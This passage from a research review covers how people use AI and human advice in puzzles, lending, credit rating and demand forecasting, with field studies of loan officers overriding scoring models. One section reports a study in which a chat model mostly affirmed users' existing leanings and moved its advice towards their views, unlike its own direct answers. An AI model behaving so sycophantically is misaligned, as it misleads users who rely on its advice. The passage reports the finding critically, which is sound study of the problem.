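| Third study, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The bonus and feedback raised every score, including the score on the puzzle people had to solve alone. Wrong advice lowered the score by 12 points in the group without the bonus and feedback, and by 19 points in the group with them. That difference could easily be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but it doesn't suggest that motivated people lose less to wrong advice. They rejected more of it, but they also had more correct answers of their own to lose. With the assistant, they solved 63.3 per cent of the puzzles overall, about the same as without it.

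The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so the study can't separate their effects. This matters in lending, where a bank can pay its officers for accuracy but often has no outcomes to show them.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offered participants financial incentives but no feedback. They asked 302 online workers in the United States whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right about 55 per cent of the time. Each participant judged 24 reviews, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers had picked reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. A right answer earned 50 cents. On a third of the reviews, a wrong answer cost 80 cents, and on another third, participants earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

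Under the threat of losing money, people spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The deadline did lower accuracy. Participants normally took about 30 seconds per review, so the limit should have made little difference, but they rushed and finished in 20. One of them admitted to going along with the AI on the timed reviews.

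Haduong and Smith also varied the explanation that came with the verdict. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw the review with the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted, and some read a justification by ChatGPT. ChatGPT was given the verdict to defend and could have defended the opposite one, so its justifications could not show how the AI had reached the verdict. Participants who read them were still better than those who saw no explanation at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice, but added pressure removed this advantage. Highlighting made people less willing to accept correct advice, perhaps because it sometimes fell on words such as "is", which readers could not connect with honesty or lying.

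These differences are small, and some may be noise. In the researchers' statistical models, the type of explanation predicted how often people rightly kept their own judgment, but not how often they rightly changed it. Ten participants said they began to rely on the AI after its first few verdicts agreed with theirs. Their own judgment was little better than chance on this task, so that agreement was almost no evidence that the AI was any good.

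### Preferring an adviser without acting on it

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether people change what they do when they get advice from an adviser they think highly of. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

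Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations above the human advisers on rationality, trustworthiness and quality of advice, which is a large gap for a study of this kind. But average donations were £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment does not rule out a modest effect, because the data comparing AI advice with no advice were only about 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

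The chats suggest why the advice changed so little. The model affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. When advisers named an amount, it averaged about £36 for both the model and the humans. Yet when the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its advice had moved towards the user's own view.

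A donation has no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show over-reliance. It does show that a high opinion of an adviser is poor evidence of the adviser's influence. An analyst who discusses a loan she already favours with a model like this may become more certain and praise its help, but approve the loan she would have approved anyway.

### Bankers and personnel staff

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's research centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Unlike people who judge hotel reviews for an online panel, these participants had professional judgment to defend.

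The researchers first gave two tasks to 528 members of the public, who served as the applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which the game tripled, and decided how much to send back to the lender. The professionals later saw twelve pairs of applicants. From each pair, they chose one person to hire or lend to, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Personnel staff earned more when a chosen applicant had added more numbers correctly, and bankers earned more when a chosen borrower had sent back more money.

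Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI advice. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third group of 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate.

When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, five percentage points above chance. Even this figure overstates how often they followed the AI, because they would sometimes have made the same choice without advice, having judged the same applicants on much the same facts. Still, when the researchers held the applicants' characteristics constant, a better grade made an applicant more likely to be chosen.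 The fair AI's grades had no more influence than the generic AI's.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, but they earned no more with an AI than without one. This is a clear case of under-reliance. Gaudeul and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, but the experiment can't show that the professionals discounted the advice because it came from an algorithm. Nobody received the same grades from a human adviser, so the professionals may discount all advice.

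The influence was small, but it changed which applicants the professionals favoured. Without an AI, they tended to choose women over men. With the fair AI this tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices just as much with either AI as with none.

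A bank that relies on its staff to correct a discriminatory score could therefore be misled by how often they disagree with it. The score pushes every reviewer in the same direction, while their own leanings differ and partly cancel out, so even a slight influence can shift the totals when most individual choices look independent. This matters for the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Participants also wanted better guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

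The stakes were a few euros, and the professionals knew only six characteristics of each applicant. Some doubted that an AI could grade an interview, which would be a sensible reason to discount its advice at work. In the experiment, discounting the advice for that reason hurt their results, because the interview score came from a questionnaire and the AI had real data on how that score related to performance.

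### Executives forecasting a share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) studied a task closer to an investment decision. They asked roughly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. After making a first forecast, some discussed the question with peers and others consulted ChatGPT, and then everyone could revise. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse than those of the peer-discussion group, which had become more cautious.

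The shift in optimism is the stronger finding, because it comes from comparing people's forecasts before and after the consultation. The finding about accuracy is much weaker, because everyone forecast the same share over the same month. If 150 people expect a rise and the price falls, all 150 are wrong, but that is only one test of their optimism. Had Nvidia's price jumped instead, the same revisions would have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. Group discussion also differs from consulting ChatGPT in more than the source of advice. It exposes people to several other forecasts, and averaging those would tend to remove extreme guesses whatever the merits of ChatGPT.

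### Credit ratings over two months

Most experiments end within an hour, so they cannot show how people's use of advice changes with practice. In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran six studies of corporate credit rating, each with three sessions. The AI's ratings were more accurate than the participants'. Over time, participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice, even though they made each estimate before seeing the advice for that company.

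The team had published two experiments with this design in an earlier conference paper by Lee, Woo and colleagues, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* It describes 257 MBA and final-year business students in South Korea who rated 30 real but anonymous companies on a 20-grade scale over about two months. Participants and the AI received the same 18 facts about each company, including its assets, sales and patents. Participants gave a first rating, saw the AI's, and said whether they would accept the advice and change their own. Only those who said yes could revise. Each received 15,000 won (about $14) for taking part and could earn another 50,000 to 100,000 won for performance. They learned how well they had done only at the end of each session.

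Participants accepted the advice in 2,520 of 7,710 cases, or about a third. Each additional grade of distance between the advice and their own rating raised the chance that they accepted it by six or seven percentage points. But those who accepted more distant advice moved a smaller share of the way towards it. An analyst whose first rating is 8 might keep it if the AI's rating is 9, but raise it only to 10 if the AI's rating is 14.

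These participants decided separately whether to move and how far, and distance affected the two decisions in opposite ways. This complicates the idea that people give advice the same weight in every case. An average weight on advice would hide both effects.

The further people moved toward the advice, the closer their final ratings came to those in the credit agency's database. The theory of combining estimates predicts this when one source is more accurate and both have the same information. The students had no private information, since they did not know which companies they were rating, so their reluctance to move was under-reliance. The result does not extend to an analyst who has private information, for example from visiting a company's factory.

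How participants' first estimates moved depended on what else they saw. In the experiment where they had only the 18 facts, the gap between their first rating and the AI's shrank by about 0.04 of a grade with each company, or roughly 0.4 of a grade over a session of ten, after the researchers allowed for differences between sessions. In the other experiment, where participants also saw each company's rating from the previous year, the gap grew by about 0.08 of a grade per company. The previous year's rating seems to have given people a different figure to start from. The later journal article likewise reports that extra information made first estimates less similar to the advice, but that people moved further towards the AI's rating when the extra information was close to it.

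*The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' own summary published by the Journal of Management Studies, describes the supplementary studies. People held on to their first estimates slightly more when the adviser was human, which does not fit well with a special aversion to algorithms. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants.

People may have drifted towards the AI's ratings because they were learning to think like it, or simply because they were learning the job. The AI was fairly accurate, with a typical error of 2.5 grades, so anyone who became better at rating companies would tend to end up closer to it. Neither conference experiment had a group that practised without AI advice. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether people also began to repeat the AI's mistakes.

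The answer would matter to a bank that wants a second opinion. Suppose an analyst's ratings typically miss by 3 grades, the system's miss by 2.5, and their errors are unrelated. The best combination of the two misses by about 1.9. If a year with the system reduces her typical error to 2.5 but raises the correlation between her errors and the system's to 0.8, the best combination misses by about 2.4. Her review then adds less to the system's rating, even though her own ratings have improved.

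Drift would also distort the weight-on-advice measure. If months of earlier advice have already shaped an analyst's first estimate, she will appear to change it little after seeing new advice, and the measure will understate how much of her judgment came from the system.

### What newer experiments add to the 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the standard summary of earlier work. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combining the two led to losses on decision tasks and gains on tasks in which people created something, such as a text. Combinations also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

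The European professionals fit this pattern well. Their AI would have earned more than they did, and having its advice did not raise their earnings. Shaw and Nave's motivated participants fit less well. They solved 64 per cent of the puzzles alone and 63 per cent with the assistant, which was right about half the time. They were more accurate than the assistant but gained nothing from using it. One experiment with deliberately misleading advice does not overturn an average over 106 experiments, but it suggests that being better than the machine is not enough if people can't tell which of its answers to reject.

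The pooled experiments appeared before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so few of them could have tested an adviser that people question in conversation. Newer studies show that the effect of advice depends heavily on who chooses to ask for it. In Shaw and Nave's second study, 170 of 485 participants used the assistant once or never, and they scored about as well as people who had no assistant. The scores of the other 315 rose and fell with the quality of its answers. A firm that measures only the average effect of a new tool could therefore miss that bad answers mainly affect the tool's regular users.

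The credit-rating studies also address change over time. In a single session, a participant's first judgment is a fair estimate of what she would do without AI, but it may not be after she has used the system for months. "Human alone" performance is therefore not a fixed baseline that a firm can measure once and use for years.

### Planted errors and short tasks

Experimenters give wrong advice far more often than a firm would tolerate, because they need enough errors to study. The assistant in the puzzle experiments and the AI in the hotel-review experiment were wrong about half the time, an error rate high enough to make people who follow advice look gullible.

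In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who opened the chat overrode 20.2 per cent of its wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its right ones. Suppose reviewers overrode a credit system at those rates, and the system was wrong in 5 per cent of 10,000 cases. They would correct at most 101 of the 500 errors and spoil about 694 correct outputs, so the total number of errors would rise to about 1,090. At the rates in the group with bonuses and feedback, 42.3 and 7.8 per cent, they would correct at most 212 errors and spoil 741 correct outputs. The same override rates would therefore seem too low in the laboratory and too high at the firm.

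Real reviewers would probably change their behaviour as they learned how reliable the system was, so the calculation is not a forecast. But it shows that a difference in error rates alone could explain part of the disagreement between laboratory and workplace results.

Short tasks with frequent errors also don't capture the slow loss of attention that theories of automation bias predict. Participants who judge 24 reviews, half of them with wrong advice, have little time to get bored and good reason to stay alert. The credit-rating studies ran for weeks but included only 30 ratings in all.

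The experiments also remove most of what a reviewer could contribute. The students saw the same facts as the credit-rating AI, and the professionals had little beyond the characteristics the AI had already graded. Nobody could call an applicant, ask about a lease or notice that a shop had closed. These designs can measure whether people defer to a better estimate, but not how much a reviewer's private information is worth. To measure that, researchers need reviewers who know their own customers, as in experiments inside working banks.

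## Field studies in lending and investment advice

Loan officers at a bank have done the job for years, and their decisions involve real money. Unlike the students in the credit-rating studies, they don't learn at the end of each session how well they did, because a borrower may take months or years to repay or default. By then, they have decided hundreds of other cases.

A loan officer gets soft information from talking with applicants. These are facts and impressions that are hard to record as data, such as whether a shopkeeper's explanation for a bad year is believable. Hard information is the income, debt and payment history that a scoring model already uses. Much of the information that an officer has and the model lacks is soft, so lending is an obvious place to look for reviewers who improve on the advice.

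### Investment advice with and without a banker

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues ran an experiment in two branches of a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers used past loans from an online lending platform, so they already knew which borrowers had repaid.

They trained a model on about a million of these loans. It used seven facts about each, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation, and its predictions of whether the borrower would default were correct 73 per cent of the time. For each loan, it gave a risk level on a seven-step scale and recommended whether to invest.

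Twenty-seven experienced bankers produced the other kind of advice. Each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk level. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would think about the risk instead of copying a yes or no. The bankers made the final decision. Each banker could earn €10 per round for a correct recommendation on one loan drawn from that round.

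The bankers moved towards the AI's view but still departed from its recommendation in 30 per cent of cases. Their final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but with so few bankers, this difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with the bankers being anywhere from about 8 points less accurate than the AI to about 2 points more accurate.

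The bankers departed from about 81 of the 270 recommendations. Since each loan either was or wasn't worth investing in, a three-point drop implies that about 36 of the departures were right and 45 were wrong.

They saw the same seven facts as the AI, so, like the students, they had no private information to add. The result on quality is therefore little evidence of how a banker who knows the customer would perform.

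### What a banker's name adds

The researchers then tested the advice on customers visiting the branches and included 130 of them in the analysis. For each of ten loans, a customer received €100 to keep or invest, and decided once before and once after seeing advice. A lottery chose 20 winners, who received the outcome of one of their decisions, about €108 on average. Customers could therefore win money without risking their own savings.

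One group of 45 customers received the AI's advice, 42 received advice from a banker working with the AI, and 43 received that same banker-plus-AI advice but were told only about the banker. On the four loans where both kinds of advice were identical, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79 per cent of the time when they knew a banker had worked with the AI, and 68 per cent of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after the researchers adjusted for differences in the advice, the banker's involvement raised the match rate by 15.5 percentage points. Customers who were told only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew about both, so the idea of two advisers working together doesn't seem to explain the effect.

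The two sets of advice were each right on seven of the ten loans, and on the two loans where they differed, each was right once. The banker's name made the advice more persuasive but no more accurate. However, for the banker-plus-AI advice on each loan, the researchers used the most common advice among the bankers who had assessed it. This tends to remove individual mistakes, so a customer who relied on one banker might have received worse advice.

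Yang and colleagues report that customers who knew a banker was involved earned 45 per cent more than those with the AI alone. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to near-total losses. If a default wiped out the whole €100, eight fewer such losses in every 100 decisions would be enough to produce the 45 per cent difference, but would raise the average payoff by only about €8.

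Customers gained because the advice was mostly right. Suppose adding a banker's name leads customers to follow the advice in 155 more of every 1,000 decisions. If the advice is right 70 per cent of the time, about 109 of those decisions improve and 46 get worse. If it is right 40 per cent of the time and the name has the same effect, 62 improve and 93 get worse. A bank that adds a banker's approval to satisfy a rule on human oversight may therefore increase customers' over-reliance on the advice if the banker doesn't catch the errors.

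An online experiment with 87 participants may help explain why people follow advice more often when a banker's name is attached. Everyone saw the same advice and learned that it was right about 70 per cent of the time. Participants' decisions matched it 71 per cent of the time when a banker was involved and 65 per cent when the AI worked alone. The adjusted difference was 7 percentage points, about half that in the branches. Before learning who their adviser was, participants had guessed that a banker would be right less than 70 per cent of the time, so a belief that bankers are more accurate can't easily explain the result.

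The researchers attribute it to emotional trust, particularly among people who were unsure of their own decisions. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because they measured trust after people had decided and did not vary it experimentally. People may have reported more trust in an adviser because they had followed its advice.

### A slider on the credit score

Suppliers give trade credit, a form of lending, when they let customers pay for goods later. Costello, Down and Mehta (*Machine + Man*, 2019; published in 2020 as *Machine plus man*) worked with a company that sells credit scores to these lenders. They gave a random half of the lenders a slider in the company's software for adjusting scores to reflect their own judgment.

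Lenders with the slider departed from the credit lines the model recommended. According to Sutherland's summary of the results in *Technology is changing lending* (2021), these departures preceded larger falls in late payment and larger sales orders.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the extra discretion helped on average, but weaker evidence about which adjustments helped, since the lenders chose which scores to change. Trade credit also suits human review unusually well. Unlike a mortgage officer after the loan is granted, a trade lender deals with the customer regularly, may hear about problems before they reach a credit file, and soon finds out whether the customer has paid.

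### Small-business loans in China

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a lender in Zhejiang, China, where loan officers made the decisions until 2020 and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made them with the AI's advice. The company brought people back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, which limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers. Competition was also pushing it to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which it expected soft information to matter more.

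The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends refusing the loan. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer then decides and records the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of them. Lenders call such approvals low-side overrides, and here the officers made them on a very large scale. On average, the officers approved credit of 161,846 yuan where the AI had suggested 126,947, charged 14.5 per cent interest instead of 18.2, and gave borrowers eight more months to repay.

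The researchers estimate that the loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each and would have earned 12,109 under the AI's recommendations. Averaged across loans, the officers added 209 yuan for every 100,000 borrowed, before subtracting the cost of their time. But they reduced the estimated profit on about 43 per cent of the loans.

To find out where officers helped, the researchers sorted the officers' written comments by topic and looked at the circumstances of each decision. The table compares loans with each feature to loans without it.

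| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution (yuan per 100,000 borrowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +370 |
| Comment discusses the business's prospects | 14.1% | +220 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
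| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 25.6% | −230 |
| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | 5.0% | −380 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Application came through staff in a remote region | 12.6% | −600 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans that day than usual for the team | 41.1% | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1,000 |
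| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |

The officers' comments include examples of soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation, which was now finished. A model's data may include the debt but not the fact that the renovation is finished.

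Chen and colleagues attribute the officers' losses to conflicting incentives, algorithm aversion and fatigue. Incentives are the most straightforward explanation. An officer may be lenient with someone from home, or approve doubtful loans to catch up with colleagues, whose progress the company displays on a large screen. The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker. The researchers infer it partly from poor results on borrowers with several loans, but those cases may simply be harder for a person to judge. Similarly, an officer who asks for a bank statement the AI has already processed may be checking the file carefully rather than distrusting the AI.

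In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers on the default rate of their loans as well as the number they approved. Afterwards, comments about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses on borrowers from the officer's own province shrank. But losses on borrowers with several loans grew, and losses at busy times appeared only after the change. At about the same time, the company also separated loan approval from the department that recruits borrowers, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these differences.

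### How much did the Chinese officers really add?

These results depend on an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI, and the paper's worked example shows how much the assumptions matter. In it, the AI recommends credit of up to 100,000 yuan at 15.8 per cent, and the officer approves up to 200,000 at 13.8 per cent. The borrower takes 100,000, and the company earns 5,933 yuan.

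The AI's limit was half the officer's, so the researchers assume that under the AI the borrower would have taken half as much, or 50,000 yuan, and the company would have earned 3,491 yuan. They credit the officer with the difference. But the borrower took 100,000 yuan, which was also within the AI's limit. If the borrower had taken the same amount at the AI's higher rate, the company would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost it about 1,050 yuan.

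Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that, across all the loans, borrowing rose almost in proportion to the credit limit. But officers probably gave higher limits to people who wanted to borrow more, so this doesn't establish that a lower limit would have reduced borrowing as much. When they instead assumed that people would have borrowed the same amount, capped at the AI's limit, only two of the five measures of soft information were still associated with a larger contribution from officers.

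When the AI refuses a loan, the calculation assumes that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, but still uses the actual borrower's repayments, scaled to the AI's suggested amount. The calculation therefore gives the AI no credit for avoiding a bad borrower. It also assumes that a larger loan is no more likely to default than a smaller one.

The comments may be misleading evidence, because an officer who wants to lend far more than the AI advised has a lot to justify and may write a long comment for that reason. Larger loans also tend to look more profitable in this calculation. The study gives good reason to think that officers use information the AI lacks, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

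### Spotting a model that contradicts itself

*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview with the Arizona State University researcher Tian Lu, describes a field experiment from his paper *The Power of Disagreement*. In the experiment, loan officers and an algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and the improvement came from the few cases where officers corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

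The experiment varied whether officers could see the factors behind a recommendation. When they could, their overrides were more accurate because they could spot recommendations that didn't fit the reasons given, though they did not disagree much more often. For example, an officer might notice that a model recommends refusing a shopkeeper a loan while listing her long record of prompt repayment as a main factor.

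In Guo and colleagues' terms, the officers reduced their discrimination loss, which comes from following advice in the wrong cases. Spotting such a mismatch is a different skill from contributing soft information. The officer in the example only needs to know enough about lending to see that the reason doesn't support the recommendation, and can do this without a phone call.

Lu says the officers wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. The interview gives no figures for either effect, so it doesn't show how much a lender would gain. It also leaves out how the researchers knew which rejected applicants would have repaid.

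Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar result from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information about applicants and explanations from the machine. The combination also reduced gender bias. Lu worked on both studies, and each varied access to a model's explanations. They may draw on the same experiment or lender, so they are better treated as one line of evidence than as independent confirmations.

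### Which cases should people decide?

Many banks send difficult loan applications to people. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by HIIG, a German research institute for internet and society, describes a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow means a risk analyst reviews the application and makes the final decision.

The staff who meet customers usually don't make the lending decision. They advise applicants and can pass a case to an analyst, but they cannot overrule a clear green or red. In one interview, a customer adviser recalled parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage. A colleague told him to have the case processed manually. The parents' income had fallen for a reason that a fixed rule did not capture, and the bank could take that reason into account only because the adviser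 had asked for manual processing.

Most of the systems in the study use fixed if-then rules, and modern AI is not yet widespread in German credit checks. Some employees didn't know which kind of system they were using or what its limits were, which could lead them to accept its results uncritically or question them too much. The study relies on interviews and has no repayment records, so it can show how staff intervene but not whether intervening leads to better decisions than following the rules.

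*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an American experiment that compared human and automated decisions on car loans. The automated loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones, which casts doubt on the idea that people should take the hard cases. The people decided without the machine's advice, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with it.

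A loan application can be difficult to assess because the file is complicated or because it is nearly empty. If a borrower has six loans and an irregular income, a model has plenty of hard information to combine and may do so better than a person. It has very little for a new business with no credit history, so a conversation with the applicant may be more useful than the score. A slide presentation of *Rise of the Machines* lists thin credit files among the cases where human underwriters can help.

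The other studies found similar patterns. Compared with the AI, the Chinese officers did worst on borrowers with loans from several lenders. Chen and colleagues report that discretion in the slider experiment reduced risk most for private customers without social media accounts, about whom less information was public. A yellow light that only means "uncertain" would send both kinds of file to the same analyst. A bank could instead separate files with missing information from those where the information is merely complicated.

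### Missing applicants and single lenders

The Chinese records contain only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping information on the applicants it rejects. The figure of 61 per cent is therefore the share of approved loans that the AI recommended refusing, not the share of its refusals that officers overturned. Officers approved about 11,000 applicants in the sample against the AI's advice, which would be most of its refusals if it refused 15,000 people but a small minority if it refused 150,000. The researchers say that officers rarely rejected applicants whom the AI approved, so the missing cases should mostly be ones where both favoured refusal, though that agreement doesn't show that the refusals were right.

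The savings-bank experiment partly avoids this problem. Its loans had already ended, so the researchers knew the outcome even when a customer declined to invest. But the platform had approved all of these loans, and the AI was trained only on borrowers who had passed the platform's screening.

Most of the studies also cover a single lender, and a lender's circumstances can affect how useful a reviewer's information is. The Chinese company's collectors may contact a late borrower's relatives, and China has no general system of personal bankruptcy. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay their principal. A note that the family will help may be less useful to a lender that cannot pressure relatives, or whose borrowers can have their debts written off.

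A trial at a commercial bank should allow a more direct comparison. The registered plan, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), covers 200 loan officers and about 5,000 applications, with half the officers receiving one of two versions of an AI assistant. The researchers will record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final decision, which would show them which officers changed their minds and in which cases. The trial is due to end in September 2027. Its main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so it too may not show whether the applicants officers refused would have repaid.

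## Field studies in demand forecasting, ordering and pricing

A food company learns within weeks how many jars it sold, regardless of how its planner adjusted the system's forecast. Researchers can therefore score both the original forecast and the planner's version against actual sales, across thousands of forecasts. They can't do the same for refused loans, because the lender never sees how those loans would have turned out.

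### From the forecast to the shelf

Suppose a system forecasts demand for 1,000 jars next month and a planner raises the forecast to 1,200. The company has 300 jars in its warehouse and wants to keep 100 as safety stock, a reserve against forecast errors, so it orders 1,200 + 100 − 300 = 1,000 jars. If customers want 1,050, the company ends the month with 250 jars. If it had used the system's forecast, it would have ordered 800 and ended with 50, so the planner's change leaves it with 200 more jars to store.

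In another month, with the same reserve and opening stock, the system again forecasts demand of 1,000 jars. The planner knows that a supermarket is about to promote the brand and raises the forecast to 1,500. Customers want 1,400. The company orders 1,300 jars and has 200 left over. If it had followed the system, it would have had only 1,100 jars and fallen 300 short.

Forecast value added is the reduction in error that an adjustment brings. In the first month, the error grew from 50 to 150, so the value added was −100. In the second, the error shrank from 400 to 100, so the value added was +300. The average was +100, even though only one of the two adjustments helped. Studies of how often planners help can therefore seem to contradict studies of how much they help.

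Firms can apply the measure to each person who handles a forecast, which Doherty (2024) describes as its purpose. If the sales department had raised the planner's forecast of 1,500 to 1,700, the error would have risen from 100 to 300. The planner's step would still be worth +300, but the sales department's would be worth −200.

The measure requires demand data, but most firms record sales instead. Suppose the supplier had delivered only 800 jars in the second month, and the company had sold 1,100 and run out. The system's forecast would be off by 100 jars when compared with those sales, and the planner's by 400, so her excellent adjustment would score −300.

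### What planners' records show

The best-known study of records of planners' forecast adjustments is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which covers over 60,000 forecasts with known outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger gains, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

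About a third of the adjustments changed the forecast by less than 10 per cent, and some forecasters altered more than 90 per cent of the forecasts they received. They are unlikely to have had new information about that many products. A planner who gives the system's forecast roughly the same weight every month would produce this pattern of small, useless changes and large, useful ones.

The researchers attribute the upward errors to optimism, but a planner can also have a reason to forecast more demand than she expects. If her manager blames her for empty shelves and nobody blames her for a full warehouse, a high forecast protects her. Her decision to hold more stock then appears in the record as a bad forecast.

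Fifteen years later, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments again did worse than downward ones, which typically helped, particularly when they were large. There was little evidence that planners effectively used information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. According to Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, one such cue is a large error in the previous forecast, which may be due only to chance.

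The pooled study also found that a statistical correction for bias improved the adjusted forecasts. In a simple version of such a correction, if a planner's upward adjustments have averaged 300 jars but demand on those occasions exceeded the system's forecast by an average of only 120, the company can cut each new upward adjustment to 40 per cent of its size. The forecast then still uses her knowledge of when demand will rise, while correcting for her tendency to overestimate the increase.

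### Promotions and vivid details

Planners adjust forecasts for sales promotions more than for anything else, and promotions are rare enough to be hard to judge. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal ran two experiments on how forecasters handle them (*Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*). Participants received a baseline forecast, the average sales increase from past promotions, and extra information in words and figures that had little or unknown predictive value. The extra information led them to depart from the average.

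Suppose past promotions raised sales by 50 per cent on average, and the latest one, not yet included in the average, raised them by 80 per cent. If the average is uncertain by about 10 percentage points and the result of a single promotion by about 30, the latest promotion should get a weight of 10²/(10² + 30²), or 0.1. The estimate should therefore rise only from 50 to 53 per cent. A planner who remembers the last promotion well may raise it most of the way to 80.

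Verbal information is harder to weigh. A planner who hears that a celebrity will front the campaign may raise the forecast without knowing how many of the promotions behind the 50 per cent figure also had a celebrity. The news counts as private information because it is true and the system doesn't have it, but nobody knows how much it should change the forecast.

### Fifteen years at a pharmaceutical company

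Fildes and Goodwin, in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed one company's forecasting for fifteen years to find out why people keep adjusting forecasts in ways that don't help. The company, the British subsidiary of an American drug maker, bought its forecasting system in about 1997 and used it until 2015. A group of managers chose it by nine votes to one, mainly because it was easy to use. The marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts.

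Three logistics managers prepared forecasts for about 350 products. They first corrected the sales history for periods when a product had run out, then used the system to produce a baseline forecast. Managers then met to adjust the baseline for market news, such as the outcome of a tender or a competitor's move. The meetings alone took about 80 hours of managers' time a month.

In practice the two stages overlapped. Managers sometimes used market news to set the baseline, then cited recent sales patterns in the meeting as a reason to change it, although the system had already used the sales history. They could also alter the baseline without typing in a new forecast, by changing the method's settings or the number of past months it used. Comparing the baseline with the final forecast therefore shows only some of the changes people made.

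They had some reason to adjust the system's forecasts. Demand for a drug usually climbs as doctors take it up, levels off, and falls when the patent expires and cheaper copies appear, but the system could only extend straight lines. Even so, the adjustments often made forecasts less accurate, according to the researchers, who had more than 3,000 forecasts with known outcomes.

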